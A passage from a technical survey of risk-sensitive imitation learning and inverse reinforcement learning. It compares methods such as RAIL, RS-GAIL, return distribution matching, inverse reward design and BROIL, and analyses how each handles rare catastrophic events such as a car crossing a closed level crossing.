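Nor do weights help with sampling, where they make the noise more conspicuous. A million times an observed count of zero is still zero. Over 250 trips, the weighted estimate of A's crossing cost comes out as follows:

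| Runs seen in 250 trips | Chance | Estimated cost per trip (true value 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 0 |
| 1 | 19% | 4,000 |
| 2 or more | 3% | 8,000 or more |

The estimate is correct on average, but each individual estimate is far from the true value. Its standard deviation is about 2,000, twice the quantity it estimates. Changing the weight doesn't alter this ratio, because the weight multiplies the true value and the noise equally. With a rate p and n trips, the relative error is √((1 − p)/(np)), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100,000 trips.

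The noise in the crossing term also obscures changes in the rest of the loss. If training uses only the weighted total, the crossing term gives each trip's loss a standard deviation of about 31,600, while B's fault changes the total by 1. Averaging the noise down to the size of that fault would take about a billion trips. Keeping the terms separate avoids this problem, but the crossing term itself gets harder to estimate as the learner improves. If the learner runs the crossing once in a million trips, estimating that rate by plain counting with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million trips. So even with the right weight, a designer still needs a better way to estimate small probabilities.

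## Simulated walking robots: adding the worst trajectories to the loss

A weight on the level crossing helps only if a designer knows in advance that crossings are dangerous. Another approach leaves the features unchanged and gives extra weight to the worst trajectories, whatever went wrong. The usual measure is CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of trajectories. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) added CVaR to GAIL's loss and tested the result on five simulated robots.

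### GAIL with a penalty on the tail

The tasks for RAIL (risk-averse imitation learning) run in a standard physics simulator and involve an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The demonstrators are the trained programs that Ho and Ermon used for GAIL. Each task has a true reward that the learner never sees, and the cost of a run is its total reward with the sign flipped. For the humanoid, a cost of −9,800 is therefore good, while −1,000 is bad and typically means the robot fell early.

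Santara and colleagues first ran the demonstrator and its GAIL imitator for 250 trajectories each on the hopper and humanoid tasks. On both tasks, the imitator's results had a heavier tail than the demonstrator's, meaning that more of its runs did far worse than its average. They concluded that GAIL imitators were unreliable for uses such as surgery and driving, and changed the loss.

CVaR looks awkward to optimise, because the set of worst trajectories changes whenever the policy does. A standard formula avoids the problem:

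CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of [ ν + (1/α) · E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] ]

The best ν is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of trips from the rest. Suppose nine of ten trips have cost 0, one has cost 100, and α = 0.2. At ν = 0 the bracket is 0 + 5 × 10 = 50, the average cost of the two worst trips. At ν = 50 it is 50 + 5 × 5 = 75, so ν = 0 is better. A program can adjust ν by gradient descent while it trains the policy.

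RAIL's loss is GAIL's loss plus λ times this bracket, where λ sets how much the tail counts. In each round, the program runs the current policy, estimates the bracket from the sampled trajectories, adjusts the classifier to raise the total, and adjusts the policy and ν to lower it.

The learner doesn't know the true cost, so RAIL sets the Z in the formula to the classifier's cost, added up over the trajectory. The "worst" trajectories in training are therefore the ones that look least like the demonstrator's, which aren't obviously the most harmful. For a walking robot, though, they mostly are. With GAIL's cost of log D, a well-matched step has a cost of about −0.69, and a humanoid that falls 900 steps early misses 900 of these negative costs. Ignoring the discount, its total is about 620 higher than that of a complete run, so the fall is easy to spot. By contrast, a trip across the closed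 level crossing has a total of −68.6 instead of −69.3. Harmless differences between trips could easily be larger than 0.7, in which case the near-disaster wouldn't count as part of the tail.

### A tail of five runs

RAIL used α = 0.1. The table gives the CVaR of the true cost, where lower is better.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
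| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL has a better tail than GAIL on all five tasks, and a better one than the demonstrator on three. Santara and colleagues also report that RAIL's average cost improved about as fast as GAIL's during training. But the tail figures come from 50 trajectories per policy, so each is an average of only the five worst runs. A single humanoid run that falls at once instead of finishing changes that average by almost 2,000. The gap of 49 between RAIL and the demonstrator on that task is therefore too small to distinguish them, and two such falls would change the average by more than GAIL's entire shortfall of about 3,300.

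The worst tenth of the humanoid demonstrator's runs begins at a cost of −9,840, which is close to a complete run, but the average within that tenth is only −4,591. At least three of its five runs must therefore have gone badly wrong. GAIL's worst tenth begins at −2,641, so all five runs in it went badly wrong. GAIL was probably worse here, especially given the 250-run histogram, but the supposedly rare failure also happened to the demonstrator in at least 6% of its runs.

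On Walker, by contrast, GAIL's tail was better than the demonstrator's by about 1,050, which doesn't fit the idea that imitation makes tails heavier. The tables have no error bars, and Santara and colleagues chose λ separately for each task after a coarse search, an adjustment that plain GAIL doesn't have.

### Four objections

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) tried to build on these results in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, but they did not find the poor tails when using what appeared to be the same GAIL program.

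They weren't surprised, because the simulated tasks are deterministic. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so the only randomness comes from the policy. That makes these tasks a poor test of risk, but bad tails are still possible because a policy that chooses its actions at random can make the robot fall. Ho and Ermon's own walker results with four demonstrations had a very wide spread. Adversarial training can also vary between runs, which might explain why two groups got different tails from the same method.

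RAIL's mathematics also contained an error. To update the classifier, RAIL needs the gradient of a trajectory's total cost with respect to the cost function. The formula in the RAIL paper's appendix reduces part of this gradient to a number that depends only on the trajectory's length. A correct gradient must depend on which states and actions the trajectory contains, because those are the ones whose cost should change. Lacotte and colleagues used a corrected version of RAIL in their comparisons.

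The last objection is that RAIL's loss compares the learner's worst runs with the demonstrator's average. Suppose a demonstrator falls on one run in ten and a learner copies it perfectly. The learner's worst runs are all falls, but most of the runs in the demonstrator's average are not, so the loss penalises a perfect copy.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the aim. Santara and colleagues wanted to reduce tail risk whatever the demonstrator's attitude to risk, which seems sensible if the demonstrator is clumsy. But the penalty applies to everything that differs from the demonstrator's average. If a good driver makes an emergency stop on one trip in a hundred, a learner that correctly copies the stop is penalised for it.

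### Comparing tail with tail

Lacotte and colleagues start from a different goal, which is to have the lowest average cost possible while being no riskier than the demonstrator:

minimise E[C_π] subject to CVaR_α[C_π] ≤ CVaR_α[C_dem]

C_π is the total cost of a trajectory under the learner's policy and C_dem the same for the demonstrator. A multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns the constraint into a penalty. Since nobody knows the true cost function, an imagined opponent picks the one, f, that makes the learner look worst:

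max over f of [ E[C_π] − E[C_dem] + λ · (CVaR_α[C_π] − CVaR_α[C_dem]) ]

The learner then chooses the policy that minimizes this maximum. The full version, called RS-GAIL, adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that keeps f from overfitting to a small set of demonstrations. With λ = 0, RS-GAIL is ordinary GAIL. The experiments used a few values of λ.

RS-GAIL still matches occupancy measures, but it matches many at once. A reweighting multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a factor between 0 and 1/α, keeping the total probability at 1. CVaR is the highest average cost that any reweighting can produce, and the reweighting that produces it gives the worst trajectories the factor 1/α and the others 0. Each reweighting has its own occupancy measure. RS-GAIL trains the learner until every reweighted version of its behaviour has an occupancy measure close to that of some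 reweighted version of the demonstrator's. RAIL instead compares every reweighted version of the learner's behaviour with the demonstrator's ordinary occupancy measure.

### Why a close match can leave a large gap in the tail

Lacotte and colleagues also prove that ordinary occupancy matching isn't enough. Suppose the Wasserstein distance (the optimal-transport distance) between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures is at most δ. In the worst case, over all tasks, policies and cost functions that change no faster than the distance between states, the CVaR of the learner still exceeds that of the demonstrator by at least δ/α. The argument has three steps:

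1. Define the distance between two trajectories as the sum of the distances between their steps. If the cost of a step changes no faster than distance, neither does the total cost of a trajectory.
2. It follows that whenever two policies are within δ in their distributions over whole trajectories, they are also within δ in their occupancy measures. The worst gap among policies with close occupancy measures is therefore at least as large as the worst gap among policies with close trajectory distributions.
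3. For distributions over trajectories, an earlier theorem from optimisation puts the worst gap at δ/α or more.

The third step holds because moving every trajectory by δ takes the same total work as moving only the worst fraction α by δ/α each. Moving only the worst fraction raises the tail's average by δ/α.

In the level crossing example, suppose a step on the closed crossing is 1,000,000 away from a step at the barrier, in the same units as cost. Learner A differs from the demonstrator by that much on 1 trip in 1,000, so δ is 1,000 per trip. At α = 0.001, the tail contains only the trips across the closed crossing, and A's CVaR is 1,000,000 higher than the demonstrator's, which is exactly δ/α. Guaranteeing the same limit on the CVaR gap at a smaller α therefore requires a closer average match.

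### Tests with added noise

In their own experiments, Lacotte and colleagues added randomness to the tasks. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, one of the two pushes is multiplied 20% of the time by a random whole number from 0 to 8. In Pendulum, the motor is sometimes stronger than intended. For the hopper and the walker, they added noise to the cost instead of the movement. They sorted the demonstrator's state-action pairs into clusters (15 for the hopper) and multiplied the cost of each step by a random number that tends to be larger in clusters where the demonstrator spends little time.

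That last choice favours imitation. It makes places risky because the demonstrator seldom goes there, so a learner that stays close to the demonstrator's habits avoids risk by construction. Real hazards can also be in places where demonstrators spend a lot of time, such as road junctions.

All methods got 100 demonstrations, more than GAIL usually needs, because only trajectories in the tail provide information about it. The tail fraction was α = 0.3. The table shows the CVaR (lower is better), averaged over the last 100 policies of training and over ten training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Each policy was run 300 times.

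| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL, corrected | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL has the best figure on every task, but its interval overlaps RAIL's on every task except CartPole. On the hopper, RAIL did slightly better on the combination of mean and CVaR that both methods were trained to improve. RS-GAIL's advantage looks clearer in a second set of tables, which use only the ten best of the last 100 policies. But those ten were picked separately for each measure by their score on that measure, which a developer couldn't do without knowing the true cost.

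GAIL's tail is worse than the demonstrator's on all four tasks, so the original worry about GAIL has some support once the tasks are random. On the hopper, though, GAIL falls short of the demonstrator by 12% in the tail and by 11% on average, and on the walker by 17% and 14%. Most of that is just imperfect imitation. CartPole is the one task of these three where the tail itself is the problem, with a shortfall of 63% in the tail against 11% on average. (On Pendulum every method did badly.)

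A version of RS-GAIL based on the Wasserstein distance, tested only on CartPole, reached a CVaR of −59, compared with −30 for GAIL with the same distance. Both are far from the demonstrator's −294. Lacotte and colleagues suspect their networks were too small for this version.

### Demonstrators with memory

RAIL and RS-GAIL train policies that depend only on the current state, but a demonstrator who cares about risk often doesn't behave that way. A courier might wait for a gap in the traffic when ahead of schedule but take a chance at the same junction when running late. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that risk-sensitive demonstrators are likely to act on the reward they have collected so far, which a memoryless model can't represent. Muni, Derman and colleagues, in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using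 Imitation Learning?*, make a similar case, citing experiments in behavioural economics which show that people are sensitive to risk and draw on past experience.

The three-step task in Lazzati and Metelli's work on return distribution matching shows what goes wrong. At the second step, the agent moves at random to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent can choose a reward of 1 or 0. The demonstrator chooses whichever reward it didn't get at the second step, so its total is always 1.

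A memoryless policy has the same action probabilities in the final state whichever path led there. If it collects 1 with probability ½, its total averages 1, as it should, but is 0 on a quarter of runs, 1 on half and 2 on the remaining quarter. Collecting 1 every time removes the zeros and gives a total of 2 on half the runs, which is better for the agent but isn't what the demonstrator does. No choice of probability reproduces the demonstrator's distribution of totals. RAIL and RS-GAIL have the same limit, however much data they have.

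### Matching the whole distribution of totals

Lazzati and Metelli published return distribution matching at ICLR 2026. The method aims to match the whole distribution of returns (the total rewards of trajectories) instead of only its mean and one part of its tail. If the Wasserstein error is ε, the CVaR error is at most ε/α at every level α, whereas the δ/α of Lacotte and colleagues is only a lower bound on the worst-case error when occupancies match closely.

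They give two algorithms, both of which require the reward to be known. Each algorithm rounds rewards to multiples of a small step θ to keep the bookkeeping manageable.

*RS-BC* is a form of behaviour cloning that tracks the reward collected so far and needs no simulator. It counts how often the demonstrator took each action for each combination of state, time step and reward so far, and then acts with the same frequencies. If it has no data for a combination, it picks an action at random.

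*RS-KT* requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. It makes a histogram of the demonstrator's returns, then finds the policy whose returns are closest to that histogram by solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast methods exist).

For S states, A actions and H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the numbers of demonstrations that are enough for an error of ε grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

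- RS-BC: S · A · H⁶ / ε³
- RS-KT: H² / ε²

The second line doesn't contain the number of states because RS-KT only has to estimate a distribution of single numbers from the demonstrations, and it gets the rest from its knowledge of the environment. The choice of distance also matters. Total variation counts a return of 2.01 as completely different from a return of 2. Lazzati and Metelli construct tasks where the number of demonstrations has to grow exponentially with the number of steps if error is measured in this distance. With 11 states and 10 steps, just under a billion demonstrations can still leave an expected error of 0.18 or more out of a maximum of 1.

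The algorithms were tested on 50 randomly generated problems, each with two states, two actions and five steps, using demonstrators with memory. The numbers are average Wasserstein distances from the demonstrator's returns.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |

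Ordinary behaviour cloning stops improving early because it has no memory, however much data it gets. When the demonstrator had no memory either, RS-BC's advantage disappeared. With 10,000 demonstrations, behaviour cloning reached 0.003 and RS-BC 0.004, and with only 20, behaviour cloning was ahead by 0.085 to 0.102. Keeping a running total splits the same data into more cases, which has no benefit if the demonstrator never uses the total.

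A large number of states also causes problems. With 300 states, RS-BC's error was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations and had barely improved since the first 20. By then, the histogram that RS-KT uses had an error of 0.008, which guarantees that the final policy's error is at most twice that. To save time, Lazzati and Metelli didn't run the full RS-KT algorithm at that size. With rounding as coarse as θ = 0.5, RS-KT did worse than plain behaviour cloning, and its error stayed above 0.1 even with 10,000 demonstrations.

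All of this applies to small problems in which a program can list every state. Someone who knows the reward could train on it directly, so here the demonstrations are useful mainly for showing the demonstrator's attitude to risk. When the reward is unknown but the environment is known, Lazzati and Metelli prove that around S · A · H³ / ε² demonstrations contain enough information to match the returns under every possible reward at once. They don't have a practical algorithm for doing this.

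### Learning the risk from what the demonstrator avoids

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume a known reward, but try to learn its whole distribution from recorded demonstrations, assuming that the reward for the same action can vary between occasions. They look for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns *stochastically dominate* the learner's, meaning that the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return. They then train the policy using a risk measure such as CVaR.

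In a small grid with two goals, one of which gave an unpredictable reward, a cautious demonstrator went to the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. From those runs, without observing any rewards, the method inferred that the other goal's reward was high on average but varied a lot. This is promising for handling catastrophes, because a careful demonstrator's data contain plenty of avoidance and few accidents. But avoidance is ambiguous, since a driver who never takes a certain road may think it dangerous or merely slow. The method can distinguish these explanations only by assuming a particular attitude to risk.

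Wu and colleagues also tested simulated robots that receive random penalties. The running robot, for instance, loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at every step on which it goes too fast. With ten demonstrations from a risk-averse program, their method scored 3,469 on this task, against 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for behaviour cloning. On the hopper, it scored 886, against 892 for the demonstrator and 346 for behaviour cloning. When they replaced stochastic dominance with matching of averages and changed nothing else, a rescaled score on the running task fell from 1.0 to 0.22.

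The paper describes the penalty as a model of rare but catastrophic failures, but a one-in-ten chance per step isn't rare. A robot that spends 500 steps going too fast receives about 50 penalties, or 3,500 points, and the total varies by only about 470 points from run to run. An ordinary average easily captures the effect of these penalties. The scores are also averages, so they give little information about the worst runs.

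### Penalising the mismatch of single trajectories

Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, go back to occupancy matching and change what gets averaged. Ordinary matching first averages over trajectories and then measures the distance to the demonstrator. They measure the distance for each trajectory separately, as the sum of squared differences between its own visit frequencies and the demonstrator's, and then combine the distances with a formula that emphasises large ones:

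(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · distance) ]

For β close to 0, this is the average distance. As β grows, the worst trajectories dominate. The policy has to keep track of where it has been on the current run, and picks each action by simulating possible futures.

One of their tests addresses a demonstrator who was lucky. On a grid of 100 squares, some squares are difficult terrain where the learner can get stuck, but the recorded demonstrator crosses them without ever getting stuck. A learner that copies the route faithfully will sometimes end up trapped. Over 128 runs for each setting, the distances were:

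| β | Average distance | Worst distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

The middle row is attractive because the worst run improves by a fifth while the average hardly changes. The worst case out of 128 is a single run, though, so the exact numbers would change in a repeat test. With β = 500, the learner kept almost entirely to easy ground for the first 40 steps and crossed the difficult terrain later, when getting stuck would affect less of the run.

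This works because methods that measure harm by mismatch are good at detecting disasters that take up a lot of time. A learner trapped in one square for half the run has very different visit frequencies from the demonstrator. But a car that spends one step in 100 on a closed level crossing has a squared distance of only about 0.0002 from an otherwise identical trip, and no reasonable β would pick that out. RAIL has the same limitation, since it detects a fall mainly by the hundreds of steps missing afterwards.

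### How rare an event a tail objective can reach

Suppose that an event has probability p per trajectory, that p is smaller than α, and that the event is bad enough to put a trajectory in the tail. If it adds a cost C, it adds p · C to the average cost and (p/α) · C to the CVaR. So CVaR multiplies the weight of a rare event by 1/α. A smaller α gives a larger weight but leaves fewer trajectories to learn from. For an event that happens once in 1,000 trajectories, and batches of 100 trajectories as in Lacotte and colleagues' training:

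| α | Weight of the event in CVaR | Trajectories in the tail of each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0033 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |

At α = 0.1, the level RAIL uses, the event makes up 1% of the tail, and the other 99% is moderately bad runs. Whatever α is, about 90% of batches don't contain the event, and the policy can't learn anything about it from those batches. RAIL's 50 test runs would have had a 5% chance of including it.

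The learner can at least make more runs in a simulator. RS-GAIL and return distribution matching also need the demonstrator's tail, which has to come from demonstrations. Take a task with five steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose a designer wants the CVaR at α = 0.0001 to be right to within 0.1. By the ε/α bound, the return distributions must be within 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 of each other. RS-KT's bound then asks for

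H² / ε² = 25 / 0.0000000001 = 250 billion

demonstrations, ignoring constants. In the small simulated problems with demonstrators who had memory, RS-BC's error after 10,000 demonstrations was 0.005. At α = 0.001, that guarantees a CVaR error of at most 5, which is the entire range of possible returns and so no guarantee at all.

The figure of 250 billion is sufficient but probably far more than necessary, because it comes from matching a whole distribution very precisely when only one number has to be right. Estimating the demonstrator's CVaR directly takes fewer demonstrations. The average of the worst αn out of n returns, each between 0 and 5, has a standard error of at most about 5/√(αn), so an error of 0.1 takes about 2,500 trajectories in the tail. At α = 0.0001, that still means 25 million demonstrations.

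Even with unlimited data, a tail objective needs someone to supply a cost that reflects how bad each event is. Suppose that, for lack of a better cost, a step on the closed crossing and a step at the wrong speed both count as 1. On average, learner A is then off by 0.001 steps per trip and learner B by 1. At α = 0.001, CVaR can multiply A's error by at most 1,000, which makes the two learners equal. A smaller α doesn't help, because trips across the closed crossing already fill the tail. A's error reaches that maximum only if one step on the crossing is enough to make a trip one of the worst in 1,000, which is unlikely when the number of fast steps varies by about five from trip to trip. With the true cost of 1,000,000, the event would certainly be in the tail, but the plain average would already rank A as 1,000 times worse than B.

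## Gridworlds where the danger is missing from the demonstrations

Demonstrations don't record how bad an event is if it never occurs in them, even though a human driver presumably knows that hitting a train is worse than driving slightly too fast. An event can be absent because the demonstrator avoided it, because the demonstrator took a risk and got away with it, or because the hazard didn't exist where the demonstrations took place. Researchers have studied all three cases in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares where a program can often work out the best policy exactly.

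### A demonstrator who avoids the danger

In inverse reinforcement learning, many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) point out in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* that a learner may therefore be unable to tell an injury from an inconvenience.

Suppose a driver has two ways home. The short road saves 2 minutes but has a 1% chance of a collision. The long road is the better choice if a collision is worse than losing 200 minutes. Someone who watches the driver take the long road every day for ten years learns only that a collision is worse than that. The data fit both a scratched bumper that is as bad as losing 300 minutes and a death that is as bad as losing 10 million.

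A learner that faces the same two roads doesn't need to know the exact collision penalty, because any value above 200 leads to the right choice. But if roadworks make the long road 60 minutes slower than the short one, the right choice depends on whether the penalty is above 6,000. A learner that has settled on 300 will take the short road.

Hanslope and Aitchison tested the problem on a four-by-six grid. A cliff runs along one edge, with the goal at the end of it. Falling off ends the run with a very large penalty, reaching the goal ends it with a moderate reward, and every move carries a small penalty.

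Their baseline assumes a slightly unreliable demonstrator, who picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward to expect after that action. With unlimited data this recovers the correct reward, because even terrible actions have some probability, and worse ones have less. But the probability falls exponentially as actions get worse. With β = 1, an action that is worse than the best one by 10 comes up about once for every 22,000 uses of the best one, and an action worse by 20 comes up about once for every 500 million. No realistic data set could distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 1,000. From 10,000 simulated runs, the baseline located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling.

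### Carefulness as evidence of harm

People take more care near a serious hazard. A robot operator, for example, slows the robot down when a person is close by. A young animal can learn to fear a predator from a parent's reaction, without seeing an attack. Hanslope and Aitchison therefore added carefulness to the grid. Each action is now a direction plus a level of care c. The agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and otherwise in a random direction. The penalty for a move rises in proportion to c.

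A calculation that ignores everything after the current move shows why this helps. Let k be the penalty for one level of care, q the chance that a failed move goes over the cliff, and C the penalty for falling.

expected cost at level c = k · c + 2^(−c) · q · C

Going from level c to level c + 1 costs k and saves 2^(−(c+1)) · q · C. A sensible agent that stops at level c must therefore have a penalty in the range

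2^c · k/q ≤ C ≤ 2^(c+1) · k/q

With k = 1 and q = ¼, level 3 implies a penalty between 32 and 64, and level 10 implies one between 4,096 and 8,192. Each extra level doubles the implied penalty, so a small range of visible behaviour covers a wide range of harms. The agent also shows this care every time it walks along the cliff, even if it never falls. If the highest level is 14, penalties above about 65,000 are again indistinguishable.

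For the main test, a program planned the best policy with 14 levels of care. This policy took more care near the cliff and often moved away from it. From 100 runs of the policy, the inverse method recovered the severity of the fall. Then one of the two authors played ten games, holding a key down for longer to move more carefully. Human players don't always choose the same action in the same place, so a second version of the method looked for rewards under which other actions would rarely have been better than the player's. The inferred rewards varied considerably, probably because there were only ten games, but they still penalized falling severely.

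The result is promising, but the test was easy. The player knew how bad the cliff was and entered the level of care directly, whereas a robot would have to infer care from something like the speed of a movement. The baseline also used a different inference method and moves that never failed, so carefulness may not explain the whole difference. The computer test capped rewards at 1,000, and the method favours rewards that separate the best action from the next best by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten widens the margins without changing the behaviour, so the cap sets the overall scale, and only the ratio between the penalty and the reward given up by taking care is informative.

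The calculation also uses the product q · C, so a demonstrator who thinks falls are ten times more likely than they are will take as much care as one who thinks they are ten times worse. The learner therefore has to know how the world responds to actions and assume that the demonstrator knows too.

A learner that matched the player's occupancy measure would copy the player's caution even without an estimate of C. The estimate is useful when the learner has to plan on a new map, or when a designer wants to know which imitation errors matter most.

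### A demonstrator who was lucky

Santos and colleagues, whose risk-aware imitation method penalises the mismatch of single trajectories, give a small example of a misleading demonstration. From the starting state, a safe action always leads to the same safe state, while a risky action leads either to a better state or to a trap. The demonstrator chose the risky action twice, reached the better state both times, and chose the safe action from then on. The learner receives only the visit frequencies of that run: roughly half the time at the start, a third in the safe state, a fifth in the better state, and none in the trap.

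Two escapes are weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence they rule out only trap probabilities above 78%. An inverse method that assumes sensible choices would also conclude that the trap was unlikely or not so bad, which is the opposite of the mistake at the cliff.

Even a learner that knows about the trap has a conflict between copying the demonstrator and staying out of trouble. Take rounded frequencies of 0.5, 0.32, 0.18 and 0 for the four states, and measure mismatch by the sum of squared differences, as Santos and colleagues do. (They count actions as well as states, which this calculation leaves out.)

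- A learner that always plays safe, with half its time at the start and half in the safe state, has a mismatch of about 0.065.
- A learner that copies the risk and escapes has a mismatch of about 0.
- A learner that spends 20% of the run at the start and 80% in the trap has a mismatch of about 0.86.

A learner that minimises the average mismatch should copy the risky behaviour whenever its chance of ending up in the trap is below about 7.5%. With the exponential formula and β = 10, that threshold drops to about 1 in 6,000. In 100 simulated runs per setting, raising β improved the worst runs and made the typical run worse, as expected.

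But the learner could weigh the risk only because it planned with a simulator that included the true trap probability, which was missing from the demonstrations.

In Santos and colleagues' larger grid, 20 of the 100 squares are difficult terrain, each with a 10% chance of trapping a visitor. The recorded route covers every square, but the demonstrator was exempt from getting stuck. A traveller subject to the same rules as other visitors would complete the route without getting stuck about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

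More demonstrations reduce the role of luck, as long as the bad outcomes stay in the data. If a company deletes every trip with a crash before training, the data includes only the risky manoeuvres that didn't end in a crash, and collecting more trips doesn't correct this.

### Terrain that nobody planned for

When a hazard is new, the demonstrator's behaviour contains no evidence about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the best-known treatment of this case, starts from a reward written by a designer rather than from demonstrations. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think about it. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through if it takes her reward literally.

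Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, to be read in the light of the map she had in mind. They assume that she picks the written weights v with probability

P(v | w, training map) ∝ exp( β · w · φ(v) )

where w stands for the true weights, φ(v) for the average feature totals of a robot that follows v on the training map, and β for Alice's skill at writing rewards. On a map without lava, the lava entry of φ(v) is zero whatever she writes. The true lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero and drops out. Bayes' rule leaves the robot's beliefs about lava exactly where they started.

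The same thing happens with demonstrations from a lava-free map. In fact, one of the two approximations runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had supplied β demonstrations with these feature totals.

Averaging over the remaining uncertainty isn't enough. Suppose the robot thinks that −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely weights for a square of lava, and that crossing one such square saves four moves at a cost of 1 each. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the robot's beliefs and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

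max over trajectories of min over sampled w of [ w · φ(trajectory) ]

In the worst case, the lava route loses 10 to save 4, so the robot goes around.

A stricter version takes the minimum reward across the sampled sets of weights separately at every step. It can use the lowest reward for lava in one square and the lowest reward for grass in the next, even if no single set of weights gives both. This version was clearly more robust in preliminary tests, because each sampled set of weights needs to give a low reward to only one kind of terrain.

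Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every option's features can change which option has the best worst case, even though it never changes which has the best expected reward. Measuring rewards relative to the average features of the training map worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to it.

In the main experiment, on test maps that were 5% lava, the cautious robots entered lava in fewer runs than robots that followed the written reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers per square whose distribution depended on the terrain. Caution still worked when the written reward was a linear function of these numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots were likely to meet at least one lava square that the classifier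 had mistaken for a target. The cautious robots had a harder inference problem because the classifier's labels were a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. They had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on those labels and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

The robot avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, and as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. They suggest that the robot ask the designer further questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious robot as one that prefers actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. This can make it more cautious than a robot that judges actions by their worst case. If the sampled weights for gold range from +10 to +1,000, even the worst case is a gain, but the high variance could still lead the robot to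 avoid the gold.

The size of the lava penalty in this example came from the starting beliefs. If the lowest sampled weight had been −3, the robot would have driven through the lava to save four moves. Inverse reward design can identify which weights are unknown, but someone still has to decide how low those weights might be.

### Caution over many possible rewards

Planning for the worst sampled reward ignores how likely that reward is. In the extreme, it produces a vacuum cleaner that won't cross a red patch of floor because the patch could be lava. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise called BROIL. The learner holds a probability distribution over reward functions, and chooses the policy π that maximises

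λ · E[ R(π) ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ R(π) ]

R(π) is the policy's average return under one possible reward function. With λ = 1, the learner optimizes the average of R(π) over all the possible reward functions, and with λ = 0, it optimizes only over the fraction α of them under which the policy does worst. The tail therefore consists of possible reward functions, rather than low-return trajectories as in RAIL and RS-GAIL.

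That makes a big difference for rare events. Suppose the learner assigns a 1% probability to a step on the closed level crossing costing 1,000,000, and 99% to it costing 1. Learner A, which takes such a step on 1 trip in 1,000, then has an expected cost per trip of 1,000 if the higher cost is correct and 0.001 if the lower one is. Its average cost over the two possibilities is about 10, and its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 1,000. The method counts the event even if it never occurs in a batch of trips, because it multiplies each possible cost by the policy's computed occupancy measure. However, it can still miss a catastrophic cost that the learner considers very unlikely. If the probability of that cost were 1 in 10,000, a set of 2,000 sampled reward functions would omit it 82% of the time.

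Brown and colleagues used 2,000 samples in two small experiments. In one, a machine ages through four states, and in each state the learner either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a longer tail as the machine gets older. With λ = 1, the learner never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and α = 0.01, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Settings in between resulted in a much better tail with only a slightly lower average return. This experiment used no demonstrations, so the tail came entirely from assumed cost distributions.

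The other experiment uses a grid of white and red squares and one demonstration that stays on white. The demonstration doesn't show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues set α = 0.05 and tried two versions of R(π). When R(π) was the learner's return relative to the demonstrator's, the learner avoided red altogether at the most cautious setting. When R(π) was the learner's return itself, the learner took a shortcut through one red square even at that setting. This happened because some of the plausible reward functions penalized white squares almost as heavily as red ones, so a long detour over white was riskier.

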